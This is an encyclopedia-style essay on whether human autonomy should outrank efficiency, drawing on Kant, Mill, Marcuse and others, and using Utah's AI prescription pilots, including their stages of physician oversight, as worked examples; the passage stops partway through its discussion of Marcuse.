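# Human autonomy before efficiency: the arguments in the philosophy of technology

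## Autonomy, efficiency and whose decision is at stake

In the philosophy of technology, the priority of human autonomy over efficiency is the view that people should sometimes forgo a machine or method that saves time or money or prevents mistakes, because it would take away decisions that ought to be theirs. The view draws on Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, who both wrote about people who let others judge for them. Critics of industrial society revived it in the twentieth century, and philosophers now often apply it to software that advises or replaces human decision-makers. A small medical case helps to clarify what "autonomy" and "efficiency" mean here.

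Since October 2026, adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne have been able to get a first prescription through an app, Nolla Derm, without visiting a dermatologist. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the software uses the scan to score the acne's severity, combines the score with her medical history and recommends treatment from a list of eight approved medicines. The app's maker, Nolla Health, promises a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes for $4.99 a month, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

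Physicians stay involved, but their oversight decreases over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician checks each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. Throughout, a licensed physician remains the prescriber of record, and a patient can ask for a human without giving a reason, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

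### Efficiency

Efficiency is the ratio of a chosen result to the resources spent on it. If the result is a suitable acne prescription, and the resources are the patient's time, her money and the doctor's hours, the app is very probably more efficient than a dermatologist. José Manuel de Cózar-Escalante's encyclopedia entry *Efficiency* traces the technical sense to nineteenth-century engineering, where an engine's efficiency was its useful work divided by the heat it used. Economists, among them the former engineer Vilfredo Pareto, then applied the idea to social policy.

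The key word in the definition is "chosen". De Cózar-Escalante cites the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who argued in effect that proposals for more efficient power plants ignore the option of insulating buildings so that people need less power. An engineer will improve the plant if the chosen result is electricity, but may never build it if the chosen result is warm rooms.

Utah's doctors and officials had a similar argument over an earlier pilot, in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", which includes adjusting doses, looking for side effects and checking that the drug still works. A count of refills issued per hour would miss most of that. The state replied, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to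 Board Concerns* (2026), that the software must itself screen for side effects, drug interactions and allergies and evaluate whether the medicine is still effective. The two sides therefore partly agree about the result but disagree about whether the software delivers it. Comparing the software's decisions with physicians' can help settle that disagreement. But the software is not allowed to change a dose or start a new drug. It can only renew the prescription or pass the case to a physician, whereas a doctor who sees a patient about a refill can revise the treatment on the spot. Before measuring anything, people have to decide whether that possibility is part of the result.

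Economists have a second notion of efficiency, Pareto efficiency, that does not require adding up different people's gains. A situation is Pareto efficient when no reallocation could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose a government has $100 to split between education and airports, and proposes to move $10 from airports to scholarships for poor students. The students gain and the air travellers lose, so the move is not a Pareto improvement. De Cózar-Escalante, who gives this example, takes the standard as a reason against the change. Strictly, it favours neither split, because if each group cares only about its own share, every split that spends the whole $100 is Pareto efficient. Either way, anyone who thinks the scholarships matter more than the airports needs a reason other than Pareto efficiency.

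The philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham uses the term "efficiency fallacy" for the mistake of assuming, without further reason, that what is efficient is good. He models it on the naturalistic fallacy. David Hume argued that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is, and G. E. Moore warned against equating goodness with a natural property, since a person can grant that something is natural and still sensibly ask whether it is good. On Mitcham's view, a person can likewise grant that something is efficient and still ask whether it is good. The twentieth century has many examples of people pursuing evil goals very efficiently.

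This argument is modest, because an open question can still have the answer yes, and for most acne prescriptions it may well. An economist can also reply that if people value making their own decisions, the analyst should count that among the results, and whatever then scores best is good. This reply corrects analysts who merely forgot to count autonomy, but it assumes that enough saved time could outweigh a decision a person makes for herself, which stricter defenders of autonomy deny. The measures Utah announced when it launched the refill pilot did not include who makes the decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists timeliness and adherence, patients' access and satisfaction, safety, workflow efficiency and cost.

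### Autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for self-law and first described city-states that ruled themselves. A person is autonomous when she governs herself, deciding and acting on her own reasons and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the two requirements into which most theories divide this idea. The competence condition requires that she can reason, judge and exercise self-control well enough to pursue her aims. The authenticity condition requires that the values she acts on are her own, not imposed on her or instilled by manipulation. An acne patient meets the competence condition if she can understand what a cream does and weigh irritated skin against clearer skin. She still fails the authenticity condition if she wants treatment only because an advertiser has exploited her insecurities.

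Authenticity is the harder of the two to define. On the best-known account, from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a desire is authentic if the person wants to have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking but wishes he had no desire to smoke. On this account his craving is not authentically his, and so far as he cannot change the habit, he is not autonomous about smoking. Critics ask why his wish to lose the craving should be any more his own than the craving itself. That wish may also come from upbringing or pressure, and if it needs a third desire to make it authentic, the series never ends. Some philosophers look instead at how the desire was formed. They consider a desire a person's own if nothing distorted the process that produced it, or if she would not feel alienated from that process once she understood it. None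 of these accounts is generally accepted. This makes it hard to assess software that shapes what its users want, because their contentment is weak evidence that those desires are their own.

Moral autonomy, in Kant's sense, means binding oneself by moral principles that one's own reason lays down. Every rational being has this capacity, and it does not come in degrees. Personal autonomy, in the liberal sense, means shaping one's life by one's own values, and it covers choices with no moral content, such as whether to treat a few spots. People have more or less of it, and an immoral person can have a great deal. An app that picks a skin cream does not affect anyone's moral autonomy. A judge who lets software decide a sentence may be giving up a moral judgement, which is a different and probably more serious concern.

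Freedom concerns whether anything stops a person from acting and, on some accounts, whether she has the means to act, while autonomy concerns where her wish to act comes from. The terms are used loosely, and "positive freedom", as Isaiah Berlin describes it, is close to a synonym for personal autonomy. A patient with a dozen treatments open to her is free, but if someone has manipulated her into preferring one of them, she does not choose it autonomously. Another patient may know exactly what treatment she wants and why, but be unable to pay for it. Many philosophers would call her autonomous but unfree, though those who count real options among the conditions of autonomy would not. Having more options is therefore poor evidence that a technology has made its users more autonomous.

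On the usual view, a person needs only a little autonomy before others must respect her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, a full authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy is the barrier to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. If only ideal autonomy counted, a doctor or a program could overrule nearly everyone. Complaints about technology, however, often concern autonomy beyond the basic level. Someone who lets an app plan all her meals is a competent adult with every right to do so, but a critic may still think she governs less of her life than she could.

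All of this treats autonomy as something a person has by herself. Feminist philosophers in particular have objected to this view and proposed an alternative called relational autonomy. The term covers two claims. The causal claim, which is hard to deny, is that people need teaching, support and other people's respect to develop and keep the capacity to govern themselves. The constitutive claim is that standing in the right social relations is part of what autonomy is. Its defenders point to women who have absorbed the belief that husbands should have authority over them, and who would endorse it on reflection. Frankfurt's test would count these women as autonomous, which seems plainly wrong to the defenders.

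The constitutive claim has trouble with other cases. People who fled slavery trusted their own judgement while the society around them denied that they had any, so self-trust cannot depend on recognition as closely as some versions of the claim require. And a theory that builds approved values or relations into autonomy may imply that a person who freely chose a life of obedience never made that choice herself. On the causal claim, replacing the dermatologist with the acne app harms the patient's autonomy only if she ends up less able to judge, for example because nobody raised a question she did not know to ask. On the constitutive claim, losing someone who listens to her and answers for the advice could itself harm her autonomy, even if the app taught her just as much.

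### The person who decides and the person it is about

When a doctor consults software before prescribing, the patient's autonomy may count as well as the doctor's. The doctor is the decision-maker, the person who decides, with or without a machine's advice, and the patient is the decision-subject, the person whom the decision is about. The patient still decides for herself whether to use what the doctor prescribes. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) observe in *Autonomy by Design* that research on AI and autonomy has tended to look at decision-subjects, such as job candidates whom an algorithm screens or prisoners whose parole is automated. Their own paper is about decision-makers, such as doctors, judges and other professionals.

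A rule that protects one of these groups can harm the other, as in the refill dispute. The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately and warning that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. In the last of the pilot's three phases, physicians would review only a random sample.

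If the board's view prevailed for good, every refill would need a doctor's own decision. Doctors would keep a judgement that their training prepares them to make. But a woman might have taken the same daily tablet for six years, know how it suits her and want to carry on. She would have to wait for a doctor's permission, and might miss doses. The Utah Department of Commerce hoped to reduce such delays by offering renewals in minutes. If software renewed her prescription without a doctor, she would get her tablets on time, but the doctor would lose the decision and the chance to notice that her condition had changed. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that in July it was still undecided whether doctors should be able to veto the software.

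The board wrote about safety and the state about access and safeguards, but neither put its case in terms of autonomy. Their letters contain no figures on harm or benefit from the pilot itself. Better figures would narrow the dispute but not end it. If the software proved as safe as physicians, a doctor who still insisted on deciding would need another reason to weigh against the patient's wish, perhaps that professionals should exercise their own judgement. That doctor could not rely on the patient's right to ask for a human, which protects only patients who want a doctor.

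Decision-makers sometimes take back control in ways that harm the decision-subject. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a paper on AI support and people's sense of autonomy, mentions loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI system and pass its decision on to applicants. The officers regained some influence over the decisions by altering the data, so applicants were judged on doctored figures. The paper also describes an experiment in which people who were always shown the AI's advice felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose each time whether to see it. The second group made less use of advice that was mostly accurate, so the design of the experiment may explain the performance gap. If the same gap appeared in a bank or a clinic, applicants and patients would get worse decisions so that professionals could feel more in control.

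Giving autonomy "priority" over efficiency can mean ranking it absolutely higher, so that no saving makes up for any loss of autonomy. It can also mean setting a fixed limit on what anyone may do to a person, or only adopting a default that holds until someone gives a strong enough reason against it. A person who accepts the default but rejects the absolute ranking can consistently want a doctor for a cancer diagnosis and an app for acne.

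## Kant and Mill on handing over one's judgment, 1784–1859

### The book, the pastor and the physician

In 1783 the Berlin clergyman Johann Friedrich Zöllner asked in a magazine article what enlightenment was. Kant gave the best-known answer a year later in *What Is Enlightenment?*. He defined enlightenment as a person's way out of an immaturity that is his own fault. By immaturity he meant the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. Immaturity is a person's own fault when he has the understanding but lacks the resolve or courage to use it.

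Kant's examples are a book that does a man's thinking for him, a pastor who serves as his conscience and a physician who decides his diet. The man need not think, "if only I can pay". This is an efficiency gain, since he spends money to save himself the trouble of judging. Kant never claims that any of the three gives bad advice, and his complaint would stand even if they were all right.

Kant argues that people gladly leave judging to others because they find it tiresome and a little frightening. Those others become their guardians and protect their power by exaggerating the danger of thinking for oneself. Without practice, people eventually become unable to judge for themselves, and by then they have grown fond of their condition. Their helplessness seems to confirm the guardians' warnings. A convenience they chose freely has become a dependence that few escape on their own. Kant is more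 hopeful about a whole public, because a few independent thinkers can encourage the rest if they are free to publish.

Parts of this argument are claims about how people behave, and they can be wrong. Kant says the danger of thinking for oneself is not very great and that people would learn to walk after a few falls. That is plausible for religious opinions, but much less so for choosing a dose of insulin, where the first mistake may be fatal. Guardians also don't necessarily want power. A good physician may explain her reasoning until the patient can manage without her. The argument is most convincing where people can survive their mistakes and the adviser profits from their dependence.

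Kant's 1784 essay also concerns only people who could have done otherwise. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, points to a distinction in Kant's later *Anthropology* (1798). A Prussian woman needed a representative, usually her husband or father, to speak for her in legal affairs, so the law had imposed her immaturity and she was not to blame for it. A loan applicant whose bank scores her with software is in a similar position, because she has not handed over any judgment of her own. The 1784 essay therefore offers little to decision-subjects like her.

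Kant's "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784) mostly denies professionals discretion at work, though some quote its motto, "dare to know", to defend that discretion. Kant separates the public use of reason, writing as a scholar for the reading public, from the private use, reasoning in a post entrusted to one by others. The public use must always be free, but the state may restrict the private use quite narrowly. An officer on duty must obey, and a pastor must teach his church's doctrine even where he has doubts. Kant describes such office-holders as parts of a machine. By this standard, a loan officer whose bank tells her to follow a program's score should generally follow it. She keeps the right to publish her objections, and she should resign if the job requires something she finds fundamentally wrong, as the pastor should if the doctrine contradicts the heart of religion. Kant would probably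 object more to a confidentiality clause that stopped her from describing the program's faults than to the order to use it.

On Kant's view, handing over one's judgment is worst when nobody can take it back. He writes that a person may postpone his own enlightenment for a time, but that no one may renounce it for himself or his descendants. If a church council swore never to change its creed, the contract would be void, even if parliaments confirmed it, because it would stop later generations from correcting errors.

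### Self-legislation, price and dignity

The essay doesn't make very clear why an adult who enjoys being guided should give up that comfort. The moral theory in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) supplies some reasons.

Kant holds that moral duties bind people whatever they want. His test is whether a person could will that the principle she acts on become a universal law. A man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he cannot, fails this test. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises or lend money on them, so he can get what he wants only by making an exception of himself.

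Kant then asks how any law could bind a person unconditionally. If the law came from outside her, she would need some interest in obeying it, such as a reward or the fear of punishment, and her duty would last only as long as the interest did. A law can bind her unconditionally only if her own reason lays it down, as a law for every rational being. He calls this the autonomy of the will, and he calls every other basis for morality heteronomy. It follows that someone who keeps her promises only because a trusted adviser tells her to is doing the right thing on a weak basis, since she would stop if he changed his mind.

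In a second version of the principle, everyone should treat humanity, in herself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A patient uses her doctor as a means to a prescription, and the doctor uses the patient as a means to an income, but neither treats the other merely as a means, because both can share the purpose of the exchange. The borrower who lies about repaying wrongs his lender by treating him merely as a means, because the lender could not possibly agree to being deceived.

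Kant next divides everything of worth into what has a price and what has dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Things that serve people's general needs and inclinations have a market price, and things that merely please their taste have what he calls an affective price. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity, which means that nothing can replace it as an equivalent.

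He was not writing about efficiency in the modern sense, but it is possible to work out where an efficiency gain belongs:

1. The extra results or saved resources that make a method more efficient are worth something because people want or need them. For Kant, the worth of such things is always conditional, and if nobody had the need, it would vanish.
2. Things of this kind have equivalents. Money can make up for a lost hour, and an analyst who sets minutes saved against dollars spent already assumes so.
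3. The gain therefore has a price. Since dignity has no equivalent, no gain of this kind, however large, makes up for violating it.

A clinic that tricked patients into testing its software could not justify the deception by pointing to the hours the software later saved. This conclusion is strict enough to satisfy any defender of autonomy. Later writers have also argued from dignity for a right to have a human make the decision.

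Kant distinguishes price from dignity, but in the same passage he says that skill and industry in labour have a market price. When a machine takes over a clerk's work, one thing with a price replaces another, which does not by itself violate anyone's dignity. Kant's examples of conduct with inner worth are keeping promises and helping others on principle. A Kantian who objects to a particular machine therefore needs a further premise, for example that it deceives or coerces someone, or that it takes the place of a moral judgment.

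The contrast between dignity and price does not settle cases where efficiency saves lives. If software sends ambulances out faster, people with dignity stand to lose whichever way the decision goes. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, try to take the number of people into account. They describe each person's dignity as an infinite quantity, higher than any economic value, but add that two people have twice as much of it as one, so saving two lives is twice as good as saving one.

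The mathematics Hanna and Kazim borrow from Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, does not support this. Cantor's diagonal method takes a list of numbers and constructs a number missing from the list, but the new number need not be larger than the others. And twice an infinite cardinal number is the same cardinal number, so saving two people would be no better than saving one. A lexical ranking, which compares lives first and looks at money only to break ties, would give them what they want without infinities.

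Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status and not a kind of value. Those who have this status are the ones for whom a principle must be able to hold as a universal law. On this view, dignity limits what people may do to each other but doesn't give them a total to maximise, so the ambulance service would need some other principle to decide between saving more lives and saving fewer.

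### Which thinking a person may delegate

The obvious objection to Kant's 1784 essay is that nobody can think everything through alone. A patient who wanted to check a drug for herself would have to repeat the clinical trials and the chemistry and statistics behind them, and she would still be relying on instruments that other people had built. Kant knew this. In the preface to the *Groundwork* (1785), he praises the division of labour and says that trades in which everyone does everything remain in "the greatest barbarism". He wants philosophers to specialise too, and is sarcastic about those who mix different kinds of inquiry and call themselves independent thinkers. Either he changed his mind within a year or he never meant to forbid all reliance on others.

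*Kant on Enlightenment* supports the second explanation. In an essay of 1786, Kant accepted that testimony can amount to knowledge. For example, someone who reads in a few letters that a great man has died can come to know it once the local authorities announce the burial. Following the philosopher Axel Gelfert, the chapter suggests that Kant allows people to rely on others about empirical matters, which they could learn only from experience, but not about matters that reason can settle by itself, including morals and metaphysics. (His lectures are inconsistent about mathematics.) On this reading, the physician is a poor example of the reliance Kant forbids, and the pastor who serves as a man's conscience is a much better one. The chapter agrees that Kant's apparent ban on paying experts is "too drastic".

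The chapter also uses Kant's images to separate two ways of depending on someone. A toddler in a wheeled walker is not really walking, just as an adult who accepts someone else's conclusion without understanding the reasons for it is not really thinking. A child on reins does walk, but someone else chooses the direction. Software can produce either kind of dependence. One doctor may accept a program's diagnosis without knowing what supports it, while another reasons carefully but only about the three diagnoses the program lists. Asking doctors to give reasons would help the first more than the second.

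Kant did not object to mechanical aids as such. According to *Kant on Enlightenment*, he told his students that a formula can help the understanding a good deal if the person has first thought the matter through. A nurse who understands why each item is on a checklist can go through it quickly without giving up her judgment. Few people who use a complex program could think through the program itself, though they might be able to think through the rule about when to trust it.

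The reason for treating morals differently is less clear. The better reason comes from the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that a morally good act must be done for the sake of the moral law and not merely agree with it. Someone who keeps a promise without seeing why she should is missing part of what makes her act good, whereas a new school roof will hold whether or not the head teacher understands it. In the *Anthropology* Kant also says that each person must answer for what he does, and that a clergyman cannot take over the responsibility. That does not explain the difference, because the head teacher answers for the safety of the roof and still quite properly relies on an engineer.

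A critic can reply that people sometimes judge better by not trusting themselves. Suppose a woman is dividing an inheritance and knows that she resents her brother. She may do best to follow a fair-minded friend, and she may do so purely because she wants to be just. Kant can partly accept this. *Kant on Enlightenment* reports that he also told people to think themselves into the place of everyone else, which means giving some weight to other people's opinions in order to correct one's own bias. The chapter finds a tension between this maxim and "think for yourself" when two equally able people disagree, because each would have to give way a little under the first and hold firm under the second. Kant could perhaps let the woman treat her friend's opinion as evidence that she has gone wrong, but he could not let her friend's opinion settle the question for her.

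Many decisions also mix the two kinds of question. Sentencing a prisoner requires an empirical estimate of how likely he is to reoffend and a moral judgment about how much risk justifies another year in prison. A program that simply recommends a sentence combines the two. Other questions are neither empirical nor moral. A physician can tell a man what salt does to his blood pressure, but whether a longer life is worth giving up the food he loves depends on his own values. A rule that divides the empirical from the moral leaves out this kind of choice, which is a matter of personal autonomy.

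Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, look more at how a person relies on others than at the subject. They reject both the extreme and the weak form of epistemic egoism, roughly the view that a thinker should rely on nobody's faculties but her own. In their account, thinking for oneself has four features, each a matter of degree: working things out alone, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs in a way that does not bypass one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. A nine-year-old called Agnes who uses the writing program Grammarly has very little autonomy, but she has a lot if she is a professional editor using the same program, presumably because she can then tell a good correction from a bad one.

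This is a good answer to the charge that thinking for oneself demands too much. A patient who has sound reasons to trust her doctor is exercising some autonomy. The idea has support elsewhere. A book by J. Adam Carter and Neil Levy, announced in October 2026 on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* page, calls independence a myth in its subtitle.

A graded account still has to weigh the features against each other, since someone who trusts an accurate program for excellent reasons but no longer works anything out does very well on one feature and badly on another. Timing also matters. The editor can use the program safely because she learned to correct sentences without it, but the child may never learn if the program always makes the correction first. Bracker and van Woudenberg themselves warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people believe they are still competent while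 they are becoming dependent.

### Hanna's limits on digital technology

The philosopher Robert Hanna draws much stricter conclusions from Kantian premises. In *The Philosophy of the Future, #48*, he describes digital technology as a tool that people made for their own purposes, so they can and should keep it within the limits of human dignity, however profitable it is. He attacks what he calls the Fallacy of Inevitability. People conclude that an institution is inevitable because it is large, old, widespread and profitable. They then infer that everyone must accept it and can at most audit or regulate it. Slavery was all of those things, he points out, and merely auditing it would have been scandalous. Likewise, if a program for screening job applicants violates their dignity, people should abolish it, refuse it or transform it completely, rather than regularly check it for bias.

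This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a technology must stay because it is already here. But it applies only to technology that violates dignity, and most of the disagreement is about which technology does. Hanna and Kazim list wrongful uses, including manipulation that works against people's true needs, coercion, discrimination and mass data collection without consent. They also say that a doctor may use a consenting patient's stored records to save the patient's life, and may even have a duty to. Nothing on the list rules out freely following good advice from a machine.

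Hanna, in *Why Read Digital Technology for Humans?* (2026), goes considerably further. He urges people to refuse chatbots altogether and to spend six waking hours a day without digital devices, perhaps reading printed books, writing by hand or doing sums in their heads. He accepts that some digital technology is good and that people ought to use it, for example to share essays free online. His main reason for the strict rules is that excessive use undermines people's innate capacities to think, care and act for themselves, and that human dignity rests on these capacities.

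A premise about excessive use does not support giving up occasional use. Hanna might answer that people can hardly use the technology in moderation, since he thinks technology companies in effect force excessive use on them. But his own six-hour rule assumes that people can log off. A deeper problem is that nobody's dignity depends on how well he thinks. Hanna and Kazim insist that all persons have dignity equally, so a man who loses a skill, such as long division, keeps all of his dignity.

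Kant's duty to develop one's talents fits such losses better. He imagines a comfortable man who would rather enjoy himself than cultivate his gifts, and argues that no rational being could will that everyone live like that, because talents serve all kinds of possible aims. But he calls this a wide duty, which on the usual reading leaves a person free to decide which talents to develop and how far. Someone who lets a chatbot write her business letters and practises the cello in the time she saves seems to fulfil the duty.

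### Mill on custom, faculties and automatons

Kant treats self-development as only one duty among several, but Mill makes it the centre of his case in *On Liberty* (1859) for letting people run their own lives. In the third chapter he argues against conformity to custom. He thinks public opinion in Victorian England presses so hard on people that it no longer occurs to them to want anything unusual. He grants that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and that the young should learn from other people's experience. But he thinks an adult should interpret that experience for himself.

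Mill gives three reasons for not simply doing what is customary. For example, if the eldest son in a family always takes over the farm, the family's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it, so that the custom is bad. Or the custom may be good in general but wrong for this son, because customs suit customary circumstances and characters, and his may be unusual. Finally, even if the custom is good and suits him, he gets no practice in choosing if he follows it only because it is the custom. People exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use.

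Better advice can overcome the first two reasons. Mill remarks that a man cannot get a coat to fit him unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a coat. An adviser who knew the son extremely well might still find a life that fits him. The third reason holds even when the advice is perfect, so it is the most important objection to an efficient and accurate machine.

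Mill explains what the son would miss. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate, while someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee consequences, gather material for the decision, make it, and have the self-control to stick to it. Mill admits that the imitator might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what his comparative worth would be as a human being.

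In his best-known example, Mill imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He says it would still be a considerable loss to exchange even the men and women of the more civilised countries of his day for them, though he considered those people badly stunted. If the automatons would produce the same output and something would still be lost, the loss must lie in the people themselves.

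Mill's automatons replace people entirely, whereas a person who uses a machine is still there afterwards. If automatons built the houses, the former bricklayers might take up work that needed more judgment than laying bricks, or they might do very little. The example shows that output is not the only thing of value, but it counts against a tool only if the tool leaves people's faculties idle. The tasks Mill lists also differ in kind, since a house keeps the rain out whoever built it, but many believers would say that a machine cannot pray at all.

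Mill's argument therefore depends partly on empirical claims. One is that abilities decline without use, and researchers have since gathered evidence on this among professionals who work with AI. Another is that a person who hands over some choices ends up choosing less overall. This is not always true, since a composer who hires an accountant may make more decisions that matter to her. It is also uncertain how much practice in one kind of choice improves another. Mill's comparison with muscles works against him here, because exercising the legs does little for the arms. If judgment is similar, someone who lets an app plan her meals gets worse at planning meals but no worse at choosing a career.

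Mill's conclusion depends on how practice affects people's judgment, so he would have every reason to welcome a program that made its users better at deciding. Kant's case against handing over one's conscience would not change, because it does not rest on the effects of practice.

Part of Mill's case rests on a value judgment that individuality is an element of well-being, good in itself as well as useful. A person who would rather be comfortable than well developed may not agree. Mill offers such people a different argument, that even those who don't want liberty benefit when others use it, because somebody has to discover new truths and try out new ways of living. This is a reason to worry when very many people take the same good advice. Each of them may gain from it, but society loses the experiments that would have shown where the advice was wrong.

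Mill therefore gives autonomy a weaker priority than Kant does. A large enough gain could outweigh even a considerable loss, whereas for Kant nothing with a price can outweigh dignity. Mill also limits the freedom he defends to what people do at their own risk. A patient has a strong claim to run her own life, but a surgeon has no claim to practise her judgment by putting her patients at greater risk. If a machine operated more safely, the surgeon's development would be a reason to train her in some other way.

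### When good advice is followed willingly

Suppose a man with high blood pressure follows a diet from a program with an excellent record. He chose it himself, he knows roughly why it recommends what it does, and he can stop whenever he likes. If Kant allows people to rely on others about empirical matters, as *Kant on Enlightenment* suggests, then Kant has no objection to the man trusting the program's advice about salt. No one is using the man merely as a means either, unless, say, a food company is secretly paying for the recommendations. His duty to develop his talents does not require him to study nutrition.

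Kant would object if the man bound himself to obey the program forever, whatever he later learned. He would also object if the man let it decide a question of duty, such as whether he may break a promise to cook for his mother because the meal is too salty. The man could ask the program what he had overlooked, but he would have to judge for himself whether the reason was good enough.

Mill treats moral questions like any others in this respect. He counts moral preference among the faculties people exercise when they choose, so a person who hands over moral questions loses practice just as one who hands over his menu does. Nobody may stop the man from following the diet, because that is his own affair, but Mill does care how he follows it. He thought it to the average man's credit that he can be led to wise and noble things "with his eyes open". If the man considers the program's reasons and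 finds that they apply to him, he is still using his judgment. If he eats whatever appears on the screen, he loses some practice, though several more years of healthy life could easily be worth that loss.

Both arguments are much less definite about a long series of such choices. The man may go on to let software choose his route to work, his holidays and his replies to friends. Each time, the matter may be small and the advice good. Kant's duty to develop one's talents does not determine when he should stop. Mill says that the more of his conduct a person decides for himself, the more he exercises his faculties, but he does not say how much a person should decide for himself.

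## Efficiency as the ruling standard: Marcuse, Ellul and Habermas, 1941–1968

Kant and Mill both assume that people have aims first and then decide whether to take a shortcut. Kant's man who pays a physician to plan his diet has his own aim of saving himself trouble, and Mill's eldest son could refuse to take over the farm. In the middle of the twentieth century, several critics of industrial society doubted this assumption. They argued that people had come to judge every method by its efficiency, instead of treating efficiency as one aim among others, and had gradually dropped the aims that no efficient method served. If so, urging people to use their own judgment isn't enough, because they may already be judging by efficiency alone.

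### Taylor's science of loading iron

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor gave these critics a convenient example. He timed workers' movements to find the fastest way of doing each job. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he describes labourers at Bethlehem Steel who each carried about 12.5 tons of iron bars onto railway wagons per day. Taylor calculated that a strong man could load about 47 tons if he rested at the right moments. His team picked a labourer whom he calls Schmidt, and an overseer with a watch told him when to lift, walk and sit down. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons in a day, nearly four times the usual amount, and his daily pay rose by about 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have since doubted parts of the story.

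Taylor thought his method would also end quarrels between workers and employers. Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, quotes this promise in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941). Taylor wanted to replace force and opinion in the workshop with "the government of fact and law". A code of natural laws would bind both sides equally and settle every worker's protest. Taylor claimed that industry had never known such a democracy.

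Timing a man with a stopwatch can show how much iron he is able to load without exhausting himself, but not how much he ought to load or whether 60% more pay is a fair share of the gain. Taylor's code treats the last two questions as matters of measurement too, so a worker who objects seems to be disputing a fact. Schmidt also could no longer decide when to rest. He may have thought the money well worth it, but nobody asked the workers whether tons per day should be the measure.

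### Marcuse on adjustment as a form of reason

In his essay, Marcuse explains how this kind of compliance came to look rational. He writes that defenders of individualism in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries believed each person could reason out for himself how to live, and that society should leave him free to do so. Reason in this sense was critical of existing societies, because most of them did not allow this freedom. Competition then favoured the firms with the most machinery, and many people who had worked for themselves came to depend on large companies. They were left free only to choose the best means to a goal they had not set. Marcuse calls the resulting way of thinking technological rationality. It is a form of technical rationality, which is reasoning that seeks the best means without examining the ends.

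Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant town who takes his route from a highway map. He reads on signs what to do, and even that he should admire the scenery, and the road builders have put parking spaces where the view is widest. Advertisements show him when to stop for a drink. Marcuse grants that all this is for the driver's benefit and that others have done his thinking "perhaps for the better". The driver will do best by following directions, and he would be a crank if he insisted on finding his own way.

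Marcuse's driver complies because he has correctly reasoned that he should, not out of the laziness or cowardice that Kant blamed for immaturity. Marcuse thinks people in modern industry lose their freedom in much the same way. They give it up for what seem to be good reasons, so they do not feel that a hostile power has taken it. Autonomy then looks to them like an obstacle to acting rationally.

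The driver chose the town himself, so the example shows only that sensible people give up decisions about means, whereas Marcuse's larger claim is that they no longer choose their ends. To support that claim, he also argues that firms shelve inventions that would interfere with profitable sales, and that vocational training fits a person's character to a job that already exists. Labour movements that once wanted a different society, he adds, became large organisations that bargained for a bigger share of the existing one.

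Historians can check claims like these, but most of the claims concern profit. Efficiency is always relative to a chosen result, and in Marcuse's account the owners of industry choose that result. A reader could accept all his evidence and conclude only that the wrong people set the aims. Marcuse partly agrees, since he says that machines and techniques can by themselves promote either liberty or authoritarian rule. He cites Nazi Germany, where highly efficient production existed alongside terror and continued scarcity.

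Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) applies the argument to the prosperous societies of the postwar West. Its introduction describes a society that overcomes opposition with "Technology rather than Terror", since most people see little reason to resist an efficient system that keeps raising their standard of living. Marcuse distinguishes true needs from false ones, which particular interests impose on people and which keep them working and competing. Satisfying a false need can make a person quite happy. Marcuse therefore relies on a demanding version of the authenticity condition of personal autonomy, under which a contented worker who can reason and control himself well enough still falls short because his wants are not his own.

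Marcuse says that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which of their wants are false needs, but only once they are free to give their own answer. By his account, they are not free yet. This makes the theory very hard to test. If a worker says he likes his overtime because he is saving for a boat, Marcuse can treat the boat as a false need. A fairer test would look at what people do when their options change. Suppose an employer offered shorter hours at the same hourly rate, with no risk to anyone's career. If most workers accepted, that would be some evidence that they had not really chosen the long hours. If hardly any did, Marcuse would need better evidence than his own judgment of what they want.

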